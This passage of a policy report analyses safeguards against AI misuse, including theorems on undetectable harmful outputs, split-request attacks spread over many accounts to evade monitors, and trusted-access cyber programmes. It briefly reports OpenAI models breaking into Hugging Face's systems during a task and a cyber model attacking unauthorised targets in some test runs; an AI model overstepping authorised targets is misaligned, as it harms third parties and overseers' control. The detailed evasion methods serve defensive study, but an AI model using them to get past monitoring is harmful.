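Ball and colleagues also proved that, for any model, they can construct another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The result requires harm that is hard to recognise from the text. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that building a filter is trivial when the harm is easy to recognise. Further theorems cover models that share a secret with the attacker and filters that rewrite prompts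 instead of blocking them.

These proofs show that there are models external filters cannot protect, but not that Claude or GPT is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that their models are contrived but point out that attacks on computer systems have often begun as theoretical curiosities. A deployed model would have to recover the hidden digits and carry out a long, exact calculation before answering, and no developer has a reason to train one to do that.

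Several real safeguards also fall outside the assumptions. Anthropic's linear probes use the model's internal calculations, so they are not external in the theorem's sense. A slower check of stored conversations could use as much computation as the model did and solve the puzzle, though too late to stop the first answer. And an amateur trying to build a weapon eventually needs readable instructions, which an output classifier could detect.

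The theorem is therefore a strong reason to distrust any claim that an external filter is secure against every possible prompt. It has much less bearing on Anthropic's standard, which requires only significant obstacles on the most likely paths to a weapon. CNAS similarly concludes, on practical grounds, that attackers will always be able to exploit a classifier's boundary but that developers can make doing so very difficult.

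## Misuse split across many requests and accounts

The classifiers described so far look for individual requests or answers that are dangerous in themselves, but some attacks contain neither. In split-request misuse, also called a decomposition attack, a person divides a harmful task into parts that each look harmless and asks for them separately. For example, someone who wants to defraud pensioners can ask a model how banks usually contact customers and, in another conversation, how to make a letter sound reassuring. A filter that checks one request at a time should allow both, because honest people often ask the same things.

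When an attacker splits a task across many requests and assembles the answers themselves, no dangerous answer passes through the service, so even a perfect classifier of single exchanges would have nothing to block. This differs from scattering one question through a long computer program, a technique that helped push Anthropic towards its exchange classifier. In that case the model reassembles the question and writes a dangerous answer, which an output classifier has a chance of detecting.

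People may also split a task without trying to hide it. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the man who detonated a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case is a spying operation that Anthropic disrupted and described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), they automated 80–90% of the work.

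*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) summarises how the attackers hid the purpose of the operation. Their software divided the operation into small tasks that looked like routine defensive security work and passed these to Claude. Anthropic later identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. If the service had discarded each session once it ended, investigators would have had no record connecting the many unremarkable tasks.

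### What permitted answers give away

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, put the problem in mathematical form. Most safety tests ask whether an attacker can force a model to write a forbidden text. Glukhov and colleagues instead consider an "inferential adversary", who wants to know something and will happily work it out from permitted answers. They measure such an attacker's success by the change in the attacker's belief in the correct answer:

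leakage = p_after × ln(p_after / p_before)

Suppose an attacker assigns the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 25% before talking to the model and 90% afterwards. The leakage is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.25), or about 1.15. Multiplying by the final probability keeps the score low when the attacker still thinks the right answer is unlikely. Rises from 0.1% to 0.9% and from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, but the first scores 0.02 and the second 1.98.

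An operator who wants a guarantee against this attacker has to limit the total leakage, and the argument shows what that costs.

1. The operator sets a cap, ε, on the expected leakage from any one answer.
2. The attacker asks k questions in separate conversations. If the answers are independent of one another, the total leakage can reach k × ε. If they are related, the bound has an extra term for that dependence.
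3. To hold the total at a fixed level, the operator must therefore lower ε as k rises.
4. One way to enforce the cap is to return the real answer with probability t and a blank otherwise. The operator sets t to ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak.
5. Honest users get the blanks too, so the service keeps only a fraction t of its usefulness wherever the operator applies the rule.

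As a made-up example, suppose one answer could leak up to 0.5, the operator will tolerate a total leak of 0.5, and attackers can ask 100 independent questions. Then ε is 0.005 and t is 1%, so the service would answer one question in a hundred.

Nobody would run a product like that, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove that every mechanism enforcing such a cap limits what an honest user can learn, depending partly on how far the user's subject is from the attacker's. A historian may lose very little, while a virologist could lose a great deal. Fable 5's first biology classifier made roughly this trade by blocking almost the whole subject, including many of the harmless-looking parts of a dangerous task.

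The theorem describes what must be given up to get a guarantee, but none of the companies' frameworks require a guarantee. The step from ε to k × ε also assumes that the mechanism treats every conversation separately. An operator who keeps track of earlier requests could answer the first few freely and become stricter as they accumulate.

Glukhov and colleagues used small models to extract weapons-related knowledge from a larger one protected by Llama Guard, an open-weight safety filter. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, splitting biology questions produced an average leakage of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreaking method. Splitting also triggered the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15, even though each attack typically involved six exchanges. For chemistry questions, the advantage of splitting with Mistral 7B was small enough to be due to chance.

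### Following a user over time

Weak models could already answer many of the questions in existing tests, so Brown and Sabbaghi's team built a harder one. They had a model write more dangerous versions of public biology questions. They kept a question only if capable models without strong safeguards agreed on the answer, Claude refused to answer it, and weak models usually got it wrong. Out of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions remained.

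GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused. The best of four ordinary jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%. Splitting the questions, using a small model that scored close to chance on its own, raised it to 50.6%. Some of that 50.6% comes from guessing, since the questions were multiple-choice, but the gap between methods is still large. Splitting had the largest advantage over jailbreaks on the model with the strongest refusals.

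The next experiment measured how well a filter could tell the parts of a dangerous question from the parts of an acceptable one. The measure, AUC, is the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Llama Guard scored 0.60 on split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

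A "stateful" defence keeps a record across requests. The simplest version rereads a user's most recent prompts, but attackers can send harmless filler until the incriminating prompts are no longer among them. Brown and colleagues instead stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for classifying single prompts to 0.86 for classifying users. The retrained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on a judge that can reason about the prompts as a group.

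Even 0.86 is too low for automatic suspensions, and enough filler still caused many false alarms. The design also assumes that the operator can trace every request to one person.

### How weak evidence adds up

A simple calculation shows why the last assumption matters so much. Suppose a classifier finds 2% of an ordinary user's requests suspicious and 6% of an attacker's. No single request reveals much, but the operator can keep a running score for each account by adding the logarithm of a likelihood ratio after every request:

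- suspicious request: ln(0.06 / 0.02) = +1.099
- unsuspicious request: ln(0.94 / 0.98) = −0.042

An attacker's score rises by 0.06 × 1.099 − 0.94 × 0.042, or about 0.027, per request on average. Evidence of 1,000 to 1 corresponds to a score of ln(1,000), or 6.9, which the attacker reaches after about 260 requests. By then the attacker has made around 16 suspicious requests, compared with five for an ordinary user.

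If the attacker spreads the same 260 requests over ten accounts, each account has 26 requests and a score of about 0.7. That is evidence of only 2 to 1, too weak for an operator to reasonably act on. Together, the ten accounts still give evidence of about 1,000 to 1 (ten factors of two multiplied), but the operator can combine them only after learning that they are linked.

Adding filler requests has a similar effect. If half of an attacker's requests are ordinary ones unrelated to the attack, the suspicious share falls to 4%. Even with a score recalculated for the new rate, the operator then needs about 870 requests to reach 1,000 to 1, and about 435 of those have advanced the attack.

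If one user in 100,000 is an attacker, an account with evidence of 1,000 to 1 against it still has only about a one in 100 chance of belonging to one. A virologist whose ordinary work looks suspicious 6% of the time would also build up as much evidence as the attacker. Someone therefore has to examine an account before closing it.

### Linking the accounts

Some abuse spread across accounts is easy to find because the people behind it are careless. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that groups similar conversations and summarises what each group has in common. It found many accounts being used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic, and many others using an identical, complex prompt for sexual role-play. A few authorised employees then reviewed the suspicious groups. The analysis left out certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero data retention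 agreements.

A careful attacker would vary the wording of the requests. Brown and colleagues (2026) built a system that splits difficult hacking exercises among separate accounts and describes each part as ordinary engineering. Its coordinating model could solve none of the exercises alone, but solved 37–40% by delegating parts to a stronger model that never received the full objective. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught only about 20% of these attacks. It caught nearly all attacks that split the work within one conversation.

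Their proposed defence works while the service is running:

1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. Software converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. It adds the request to the closest existing group, or starts a new group if none is close enough. Comparing a request with group averages is much faster than comparing it with every stored conversation.
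4. If the request is fairly suspicious, or its group has gathered enough suspicious material from other sessions, a language model reads the request alongside the worst of that material.
5. That model allows or refuses the request.

The method relies on the parts of an attack keeping traces of their common purpose, even after the attacker rewords them. In simulations, it caught attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and added negligible delay to around 99% of requests. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because red-teamers reused variants of the same prompt on different accounts. But the simulated traffic contained only 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The method's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and a real service probably has far more of it.

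Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, found a more basic limit on monitors that work only from traffic. Three accounts that each ask for one part of a task may belong to three strangers, or to one person who will combine the answers. If the traffic is identical in both cases, such a monitor has to treat them the same way, no matter how well it understands the requests.

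Sun and colleagues tested this on 91 computer security tasks, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. They gave one detector perfect knowledge of each request's purpose. With a single tally for all users, it stopped every attack but blocked about 22% of the harmless requests. With a separate tally for each account, it blocked no harmless requests but stopped no attack that used a new account each time. None of the ten monitors they tested held up against attackers while blocking at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones.

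The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they tested different conditions. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among general programming and web tasks, where the parts of a hacking operation may stand out. Sun and colleagues mixed theirs with requests from honest users who wanted the same things, and an adapted version of the grouping method blocked nothing. How well cross-account monitoring works therefore depends on how many honest users make the same requests as attackers. The method may work better against biological weapons, because far fewer people need the specialised steps in making a particular pathogen than need code that scans a network, but neither study tested that.

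Sun and colleagues recommend either getting information from outside the traffic, such as reliable links between accounts, or making new identities expensive. Monitoring also works better when honest users keep recognisable, long-standing accounts, though much of that benefit disappears if attackers can keep trying after a block.

### Thirty days of stored traffic

Anthropic decided in 2026 that it could not look for these patterns in the use of its most capable models without keeping records. Its *Covered Models* currently lists the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards as affected. Anthropic or the host keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days by default, whether the customer uses Anthropic's own service or the clouds of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The data is then deleted automatically unless there is a safety investigation or a legal reason to keep it.

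Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives examples of the misuse the company looks for. An attacker may keep rewording the same prompt, perhaps hundreds of times, until a version gets past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns only become visible across many requests. Anthropic's employees cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

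Thirty days is short compared with the weeks or months that Anthropic expects a non-expert to spend on a biological weapon. If the attacker in the worked example spread 260 requests evenly over three months, any 30-day window would contain about 87 of them, which would provide evidence of roughly 10 to 1. An operator could extend the monitoring by keeping the running score after deleting the text, but it would then hold a long-term record of suspicion about each customer. Anthropic does not say whether it does this.

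The policy conflicted with zero data retention agreements, which hospitals, banks and law firms often want because laws or contracts restrict who may hold their data. Amazon's customers also objected that their prompts would leave Amazon's systems. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported in June 2026 that prompts to earlier models had always stayed there. One healthcare customer asked whether it would now need a separate contract with Anthropic to process patient data legally, and a German user called the change a deal breaker.

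Amazon has changed where Bedrock data goes, so accounts of it differ. According to the June version of AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock shared Fable 5 prompts and answers with Anthropic, which could keep them for up to 30 days. According to the current version, Amazon keeps them within its own systems for up to 30 days, its staff do any human review, and Anthropic receives nothing. The setting that permitted sharing still exists, but it no longer shares any data. Anthropic's description agrees, and adds that data from Google's cloud stays with Google.

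Keeping the data with the host addresses the privacy objection but splits the evidence of misuse across companies. An attacker who uses Bedrock, Google's cloud and Anthropic's own service leaves a partial record with each. The companies could compare suspicion scores without exchanging any text, but their retention policies don't describe such a process.

Under an exception in the June version, when a classifier declined a Fable 5 request and Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, Amazon applied the retention rules for Opus 4.8, so Anthropic did not receive the answer. The current version doesn't repeat the exception, but it still lets customers use Opus 4.8 with no retention. An investigator might therefore have the flagged question without the answer the user eventually got.

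### Who can opt out

A Bedrock customer can still choose zero retention, but cannot then run Fable there. The retention requirement is therefore much stronger than the same cloud's content filters, which a customer can leave off and still use the model.

As recently as April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a fully automated system that stored no prompts or answers and allowed no human review. The system could count how often an account triggered a classifier, and Amazon might share anonymised figures with developers, but nobody could go back and read the customer's requests. The newer terms vary by model. For Fable 5 and 5.1, Amazon stores all traffic for automated analysis, and its staff may review what a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models, Amazon stores only the flagged traffic, and eligible customers can ask it to store none.

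Storing only flagged traffic protects privacy better but works poorly against split-request misuse, because the attacker tries to make requests that no classifier flags. It can also mislead an investigator, since sixteen suspicious requests are worrying if the customer made 260 in total but normal if they made 800. Amazon would need at least a count of the unflagged requests to tell these cases apart.

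Microsoft's exemptions depend more on the customer than on the model. The managed customers and programme members who can apply to switch off content filters can also apply to modify abuse monitoring, though Microsoft warns that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning it off. Requiring approval keeps the exemption away from anonymous attackers. But Microsoft then has to rely on its assessment of the customer instead of evidence from monitoring, and a one-time assessment won't reveal that an employee has started to misuse the account.

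Stored data is useful only if someone acts on it. When Amazon identifies a possible violation, it may email the account holder to ask about their use of the service, and can suspend access if they don't reply or comply. This is sensible when the account holder is a business whose product has attracted abusive users, but if the account holder is the attacker, the email warns them that Amazon has noticed their activity.

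### When the customer receives the alert

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise for organisations that cannot accept its retention policy. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system designed with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. Customers can choose any of three options:

- They can store the monitoring data in their own cloud account.
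- They can encrypt it with keys that they control.
- They can have fully automated review, with no Anthropic employee reading the data.

Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or offensive cyber capabilities, or the use of stolen credentials. It sends any alert to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to find people to do this. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy the month before.

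For a bank worried about a rogue employee, this may work better than review by Anthropic. The bank's security team knows what the employee's job is, can check other records and has a strong reason to stop the misuse. It may also be legally allowed to read material that Anthropic's staff are not.

The arrangement is much weaker if the organisation is the source of the misuse, or if the attacker is the administrator who receives the alerts. That person learns that the monitoring has detected something and can ignore it. They may also control the logs, which sit in the customer's account under its own access policies. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether the company learns that a customer has ignored an alert or deleted its logs. As a partial remedy, the software could report to Anthropic how severe each alert was and whether anyone had resolved it, without revealing the conversation.

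Separate storage also makes it harder to connect accounts at different organisations. Anthropic justifies the system by saying it needs to correlate data across time and accounts, and it can presumably do this for all the accounts within one bank. Anthropic doesn't say whether the software can compare one customer's traffic with another's.

Until the system is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. On Bedrock, this exemption lasts until 31 December 2026. The real-time classifiers still run, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if it discovers misuse. But for these customers, nobody stores the window of traffic that Anthropic says it needs to detect the most sophisticated attacks. Someone at a large bank is unlikely to be building a weapon, so the added risk may be small, but Anthropic's case for accepting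 it depends on having chosen the right customers.

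## Usage policies, customer vetting and trusted access

A company can reduce misuse by controlling who its customers are and what they agree to, before any of them sends a request. A usage policy is a contractual ban on certain uses. An identity check establishes who the customer is. Through vetting, the company decides whether that person or organisation should have the capability they want.

### A promise, a name and a reason

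A usage policy prevents misuse by customers who keep their word or fear losing their accounts. Someone planning an attack can accept the terms without intending to follow them, and then the policy mostly helps afterwards, by giving the company grounds to close the account or sue. Anthropic's 2025 rules required it to publish and enforce a policy against catastrophic uses, but only as part of the lower ASL-2 standard.

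Some bans also depend on facts that a filter can't detect. OpenAI prohibits cyber work that has both helpful and harmful uses if the customer has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or exceeds the authorisation they have. Two people can send the same request to test a bank's login page, but only the one without the bank's permission breaks the rules.

An identity check deters people who don't want to give their names. It also makes it harder for a banned customer to return or for an attacker to spread an attack across many accounts. It can't stop someone with a genuine passport and no record of misuse, though investigators will know whom to look for if that person later carries out an attack.

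Vetting can reject applicants who prove their identity but have no good reason to want the capability. A passport confirms an applicant's identity, while a professional certification and a record of past work suggest that she tests software for a living. Even good vetting can't predict whether her intentions will later change or whether a colleague will use her account.

### Exemptions from the weapons classifiers

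Anthropic gives some customers trusted access by exempting them from its CBRN classifiers. Before granting an exemption, staff check whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies and how well it protects information. After approval, Anthropic monitors the customer's use and requires it to meet security standards.

Anthropic argues that exemptions also weaken the incentive to find jailbreaks, because researchers can apply for access when the classifiers block their legitimate work. Exemptions won't deter attackers, but they could mean that fewer frustrated scientists develop and share jailbreaks that attackers could copy.

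The company judged it unlikely that an attacker would abuse an exemption, either by getting approved or by exploiting a customer who already had approval. Its report doesn't give the number of exempt customers or rejected applicants, so outsiders have little basis for checking that judgement.

### The cybersecurity programmes

Trusted access is much more developed in cybersecurity, where defenders often need the same skills as attackers. Anthropic began giving selected partners access to Claude Mythos in April 2026, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The programme started with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. In June, Anthropic added 150 more, from sectors such as power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). New partners had to meet Anthropic's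 security requirements before getting access, according to IDM.

When Anthropic announced that expansion, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers in place. Vetting had substituted for classifiers that weren't ready, and it then became the way for defenders to get the abilities that the new classifiers withheld.

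In October, Anthropic opened this route to many more people. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, but that qualifying professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks. Glasswing members move to the highest level.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Red customers need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained for security research. The table summarises both companies' programmes.

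| Access | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | Main controls that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals who do security work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Identity or business check, secure login, data retention |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations with specialist testers, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Defense controls, plus background checks and company-controlled devices |
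| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, up to 25 users | Tests of systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Red Team controls, plus review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models | Identity checks, monitoring, hardware security keys for individuals |
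| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Separately approved organisations | GPT-5.6-Cyber, fewer refusals on Astra | Stronger verification, single sign-on |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with approval for this model | OpenAI's most specialised cyber model | Daybreak Red controls, plus approved networks by default |

Google also gave defenders early access. It initially withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026) and offered it to a select group through its Fairwind Program. This access was reportedly free of guardrails (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026). If so, preventing misuse depended heavily on Google choosing the right defenders.

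### What an applicant has to show

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the evidence required for each level of access. Individuals applying for Defense Access show a government-issued photo ID, describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Defense Access includes Mythos models, so independent researchers can now apply for a model that Anthropic gave to only about 50 participants in April, although their use of it would be more tightly limited.

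Red Team Access requires much more. An established testing firm can qualify by showing, for example, a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted document from recent work. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as public registers, and says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

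This evidence is hard to fake cheaply, but some other requirements rely on trust. Organisations attest that they have controls such as background checks, which is weaker evidence than an auditor's inspection. Unsuccessful applicants can also reapply after seven days, which is fair to a small firm with incomplete paperwork but gives an impostor a chance to learn what works.

OpenAI may ask an organisation to complete a "Know Your Business" check through Persona, an identity-verification company, before OpenAI staff assess its suitability, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Signing a commercial contract doesn't guarantee access.

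Some limits remain after approval. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at all three levels. OpenAI said that the safeguards in an earlier version of its programme would continue to block credential theft and attacks on third parties' systems.

### When vetting replaces trained refusals

Customer vetting can replace both safeguards in the model and classifiers around it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often its models completed advanced cyber requests, such as bypassing a login check or gaining extra privileges on a computer.

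| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removed the system-level guardrails around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the completion rate rose by only half a percentage point. The model's refusals alone stopped nearly all of these requests. For customers who needed such help, OpenAI trained a separate model to refuse less and relied on vetting to decide who could use it.

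The result shows that trained refusals can be very effective against plain requests, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe a version of this test with jailbreaks. Keeping refusals in the public model also means that if a mistake turned off the filters, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms, someone who asked GPT-5.6 Sol directly would still get little of this help. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so the public product depends more on its classifiers to withhold advanced cyber work.

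OpenAI has since added a different safeguard to the weights by training GPT-6 Cyber to attack only targets that a researcher has authorised. It did this after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while pursuing a task. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a test that surrounds a difficult assignment with easy targets that the model must not attack. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went beyond the authorised targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, and with those instructions it did so in none.

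This training makes accidents less likely for an honest researcher, but a dishonest one can still tell the model that a victim's network is an authorised target.

OpenAI's framework lists trust-based access as a possible safeguard, so The Next Web slightly overstated its case in August when it argued that the framework governs capability but not "who gets the keys". But the framework doesn't specify what makes a customer trustworthy enough. This omission became more important in November, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber at the Critical threshold and released it to selected customers.

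### When the exchange is equivalent

Anthropic's 2025 rules allowed reduced safeguards for trusted users if other controls gave equivalent assurance. This could be a demanding standard. Suppose a public service has one million users, ten of whom are attackers, and its classifiers stop 99% of attackers. On average, only 0.1 attackers will succeed, and the other controls would have to match that.

Suppose a trusted programme has 5,000 users, 25 at each of 200 organisations. If no other control would stop an attacker in the programme, it is as safe as the public service only if it has at most 0.1 attackers on average, or one per 50,000 users.

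Attackers make up one in 100,000 of the public in this example, so 5,000 randomly chosen people would meet the standard without any vetting. But an attacker has a much stronger reason than most people to apply to a trusted programme or to steal an approved user's credentials. If just one of the ten attackers gets in, the expected number of successes is ten times that of the public service, and that attacker has a less restricted model.

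Keeping a programme small therefore reduces the risk only if its vetting can stop attackers who seek access. As a programme grows, its operator needs to vet more accurately, unlock less or strengthen the remaining controls. Anthropic unlocks less in Defense Access, which has no default limit on the number of users per organisation but excludes offensive work.

Vetting happens before the customer sends any requests, and log review usually happens after the answer. Removing the classifier leaves a gap between the two, so the operator needs closer monitoring to notice misuse sooner. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept more surveillance in return for fewer filters.

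Giving customers fewer real-time blocks is harder to justify if they give up nothing in return. Anthropic requires data retention from programme members so that it can detect misuse, but customers that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally with zero data retention. They can then have fewer real-time blocks and no stored traffic to examine. OpenAI generally requires customers with zero data retention to set up what it calls Private Safety Processing before they use GPT-6 Cyber.

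Developers could also red-team their customer vetting, as they do their classifiers. Testers could apply on behalf of invented companies with forged references and record how often reviewers approve them. They could then take over an approved test account and measure how long it takes anyone to notice. The approval rate and detection time would be much better evidence of whether vetting is equivalent to model-level safeguards than the length of the application form.

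### Stolen keys

An attacker can bypass vetting by stealing access from a vetted customer. Software normally connects to a model with an API key, a secret code that works like a password, so anyone who has a customer's key looks like that customer to the provider.

In July 2024 Microsoft found that people were using stolen customer keys to its Azure OpenAI Service to generate content that broke its rules. That December it sued ten unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia. According to Microsoft, the group sold access to the service along with tools and instructions for producing harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the people it accused, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

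The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, so legal action could disrupt the group as well as punish past misuse, but the seizure came months after the discovery. The customers whose keys the group used could have passed any vetting process, because they weren't misusing the service themselves.

Anthropic pays outside companies to look for leaked API keys, especially those of customers with exemptions from its classifiers. It has also made keys less useful to steal. Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days, and after that date it allows none. On Anthropic's own developer console, the two higher levels already require customers to turn keys off. Anthropic recommends that customers' software prove its identity instead of storing a long-lived secret.

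A seven-day limit would seriously hinder someone who needed months of help with a biological weapon, but it would matter less to a hacker who needed one working exploit, since a week could be enough.

OpenAI's network restriction deals with this more directly. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from addresses that the customer has registered, so a key copied to a computer elsewhere won't work. An attacker who has taken over a machine inside the customer's network could still use it. Anthropic's highest level makes that harder by requiring company-controlled devices and malware protection.

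### Resold access

A customer may also share access willingly. In November 2026, according to CyberScoop, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks using AI agents and said some attackers were using illicitly resold access to models.

OpenAI bans Daybreak customers from reselling access or passing other people's requests through their accounts. Anthropic can remove customers who serve others without approval. Both are usage policies, and a reseller who expects to earn more than the account is worth may ignore them.

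Technical controls designed for stolen keys don't work well against resellers, who can collect requests from strangers and forward them from an approved address with a valid login. User limits might not help either, because one approved account could serve many buyers. The operator's best clue may be the traffic. If a company said it would test its own software but sent requests about dozens of unrelated targets in several languages, that would look suspicious, though a busy testing firm could produce a similar pattern.

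### The customer's own users

Many legitimate businesses also pass on other people's requests. A company might build a chatbot for a million users on Amazon's Bedrock. Amazon knows who the company is, but the company may be the only one that knows who typed a dangerous question.

When AWS detects possible abuse, it sends the customer a small sample of prompt identifiers and tells it to acknowledge the report within 24 hours, investigate, look for wider patterns, deal with the users responsible and report back. This can work well if the customer keeps logs and knows its users. Bans achieve little if the customer accepts disposable email addresses, because a banned user can register again with a new one.

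The cyber programmes avoid much of this problem by restricting what customers can offer. Anthropic can approve a security firm to provide a managed service, in which the firm's staff use Claude and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. Anthropic is also accepting applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let outside users prompt the model. OpenAI similarly lets trained staff at partner companies operate its cyber models for clients.

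These rules keep the vetted firm responsible for every prompt, but they rule out many useful products. A developer would struggle to apply them to all its models, because one of the main reasons businesses buy access is to build products for other people.

An identity check also has to collect the information a restriction depends on. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos in June 2026, Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Its present checks for individual security researchers wouldn't always establish nationality, because it accepts driver's licences, which many foreign residents can get. Verifying that a business is American wouldn't establish its users' nationality either, because it may employ foreign nationals.

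### Know-your-customer rules

Know-your-customer laws require banks to identify their customers and watch for signs of crime. Several proposals would extend this idea to the companies that supply computing power for AI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed checks on customers who buy enough computing power to develop the most advanced models.

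In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department hadn't finalized the rule when the Biden administration ended in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that the reporting requirement was based on. The identity requirement was based on a separate order from 2021.

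Even if finalized, this rule would have covered only part of the problem, because it concerned customers who rent computers to run their own software. Someone who pays for a subscription to prompt a finished model needs very little computing power of their own and might not count as a customer under the rule. That subscriber could still be more dangerous than a company training a harmless model on thousands of chips.

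A legal duty to vet customers would have a clear advantage over voluntary programmes, because a customer rejected by one company couldn't simply go to another that did no vetting. It wouldn't cover open-weight models that people run on their own machines, and it would need to require more than identification, since the keys stolen in the Microsoft case belonged to real customers.

### Privacy and fair access

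A company has to ask every customer to find out which ones are foreign. General identity checks would therefore affect many people who have no interest in dangerous capabilities. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, and attaching a verified name to those conversations would make a leak much more harmful. Some journalists and political dissidents might stop using the service.

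Companies can reduce this intrusion by checking only customers who want sensitive capabilities. Anthropic doesn't require customers to join its cyber programme for everyday tasks such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws. An outside verification company could also confirm that an applicant had passed the checks without giving the developer their name. If it gave each person a permanent code, the developer could tell when several accounts belonged to the same person without learning who that person was. The verification company would still hold the identity documents and need to protect them.

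Strict vetting makes it harder to distribute access fairly. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that restricted access helps companies that can afford compliance contracts, while independent maintainers of open-source software face a growing number of automated discoveries. Those companies often depend on the maintainers' code, so leaving the maintainers without good tools could hurt the companies too. OpenAI itself says advanced defensive capabilities shouldn't be concentrated in a few hands.

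Both companies have partly answered this objection by accepting individuals. Anthropic says open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access, and OpenAI accepts individual applications for Daybreak Blue. But Blue customers get only the standard safeguards on Astra and other recent models, and individuals cannot use the ordinary application routes for either company's offensive tiers. Even a researcher with a strong record who works alone and needs to write exploits would have to join an approved organisation.

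## Models that the platform hosts but did not train

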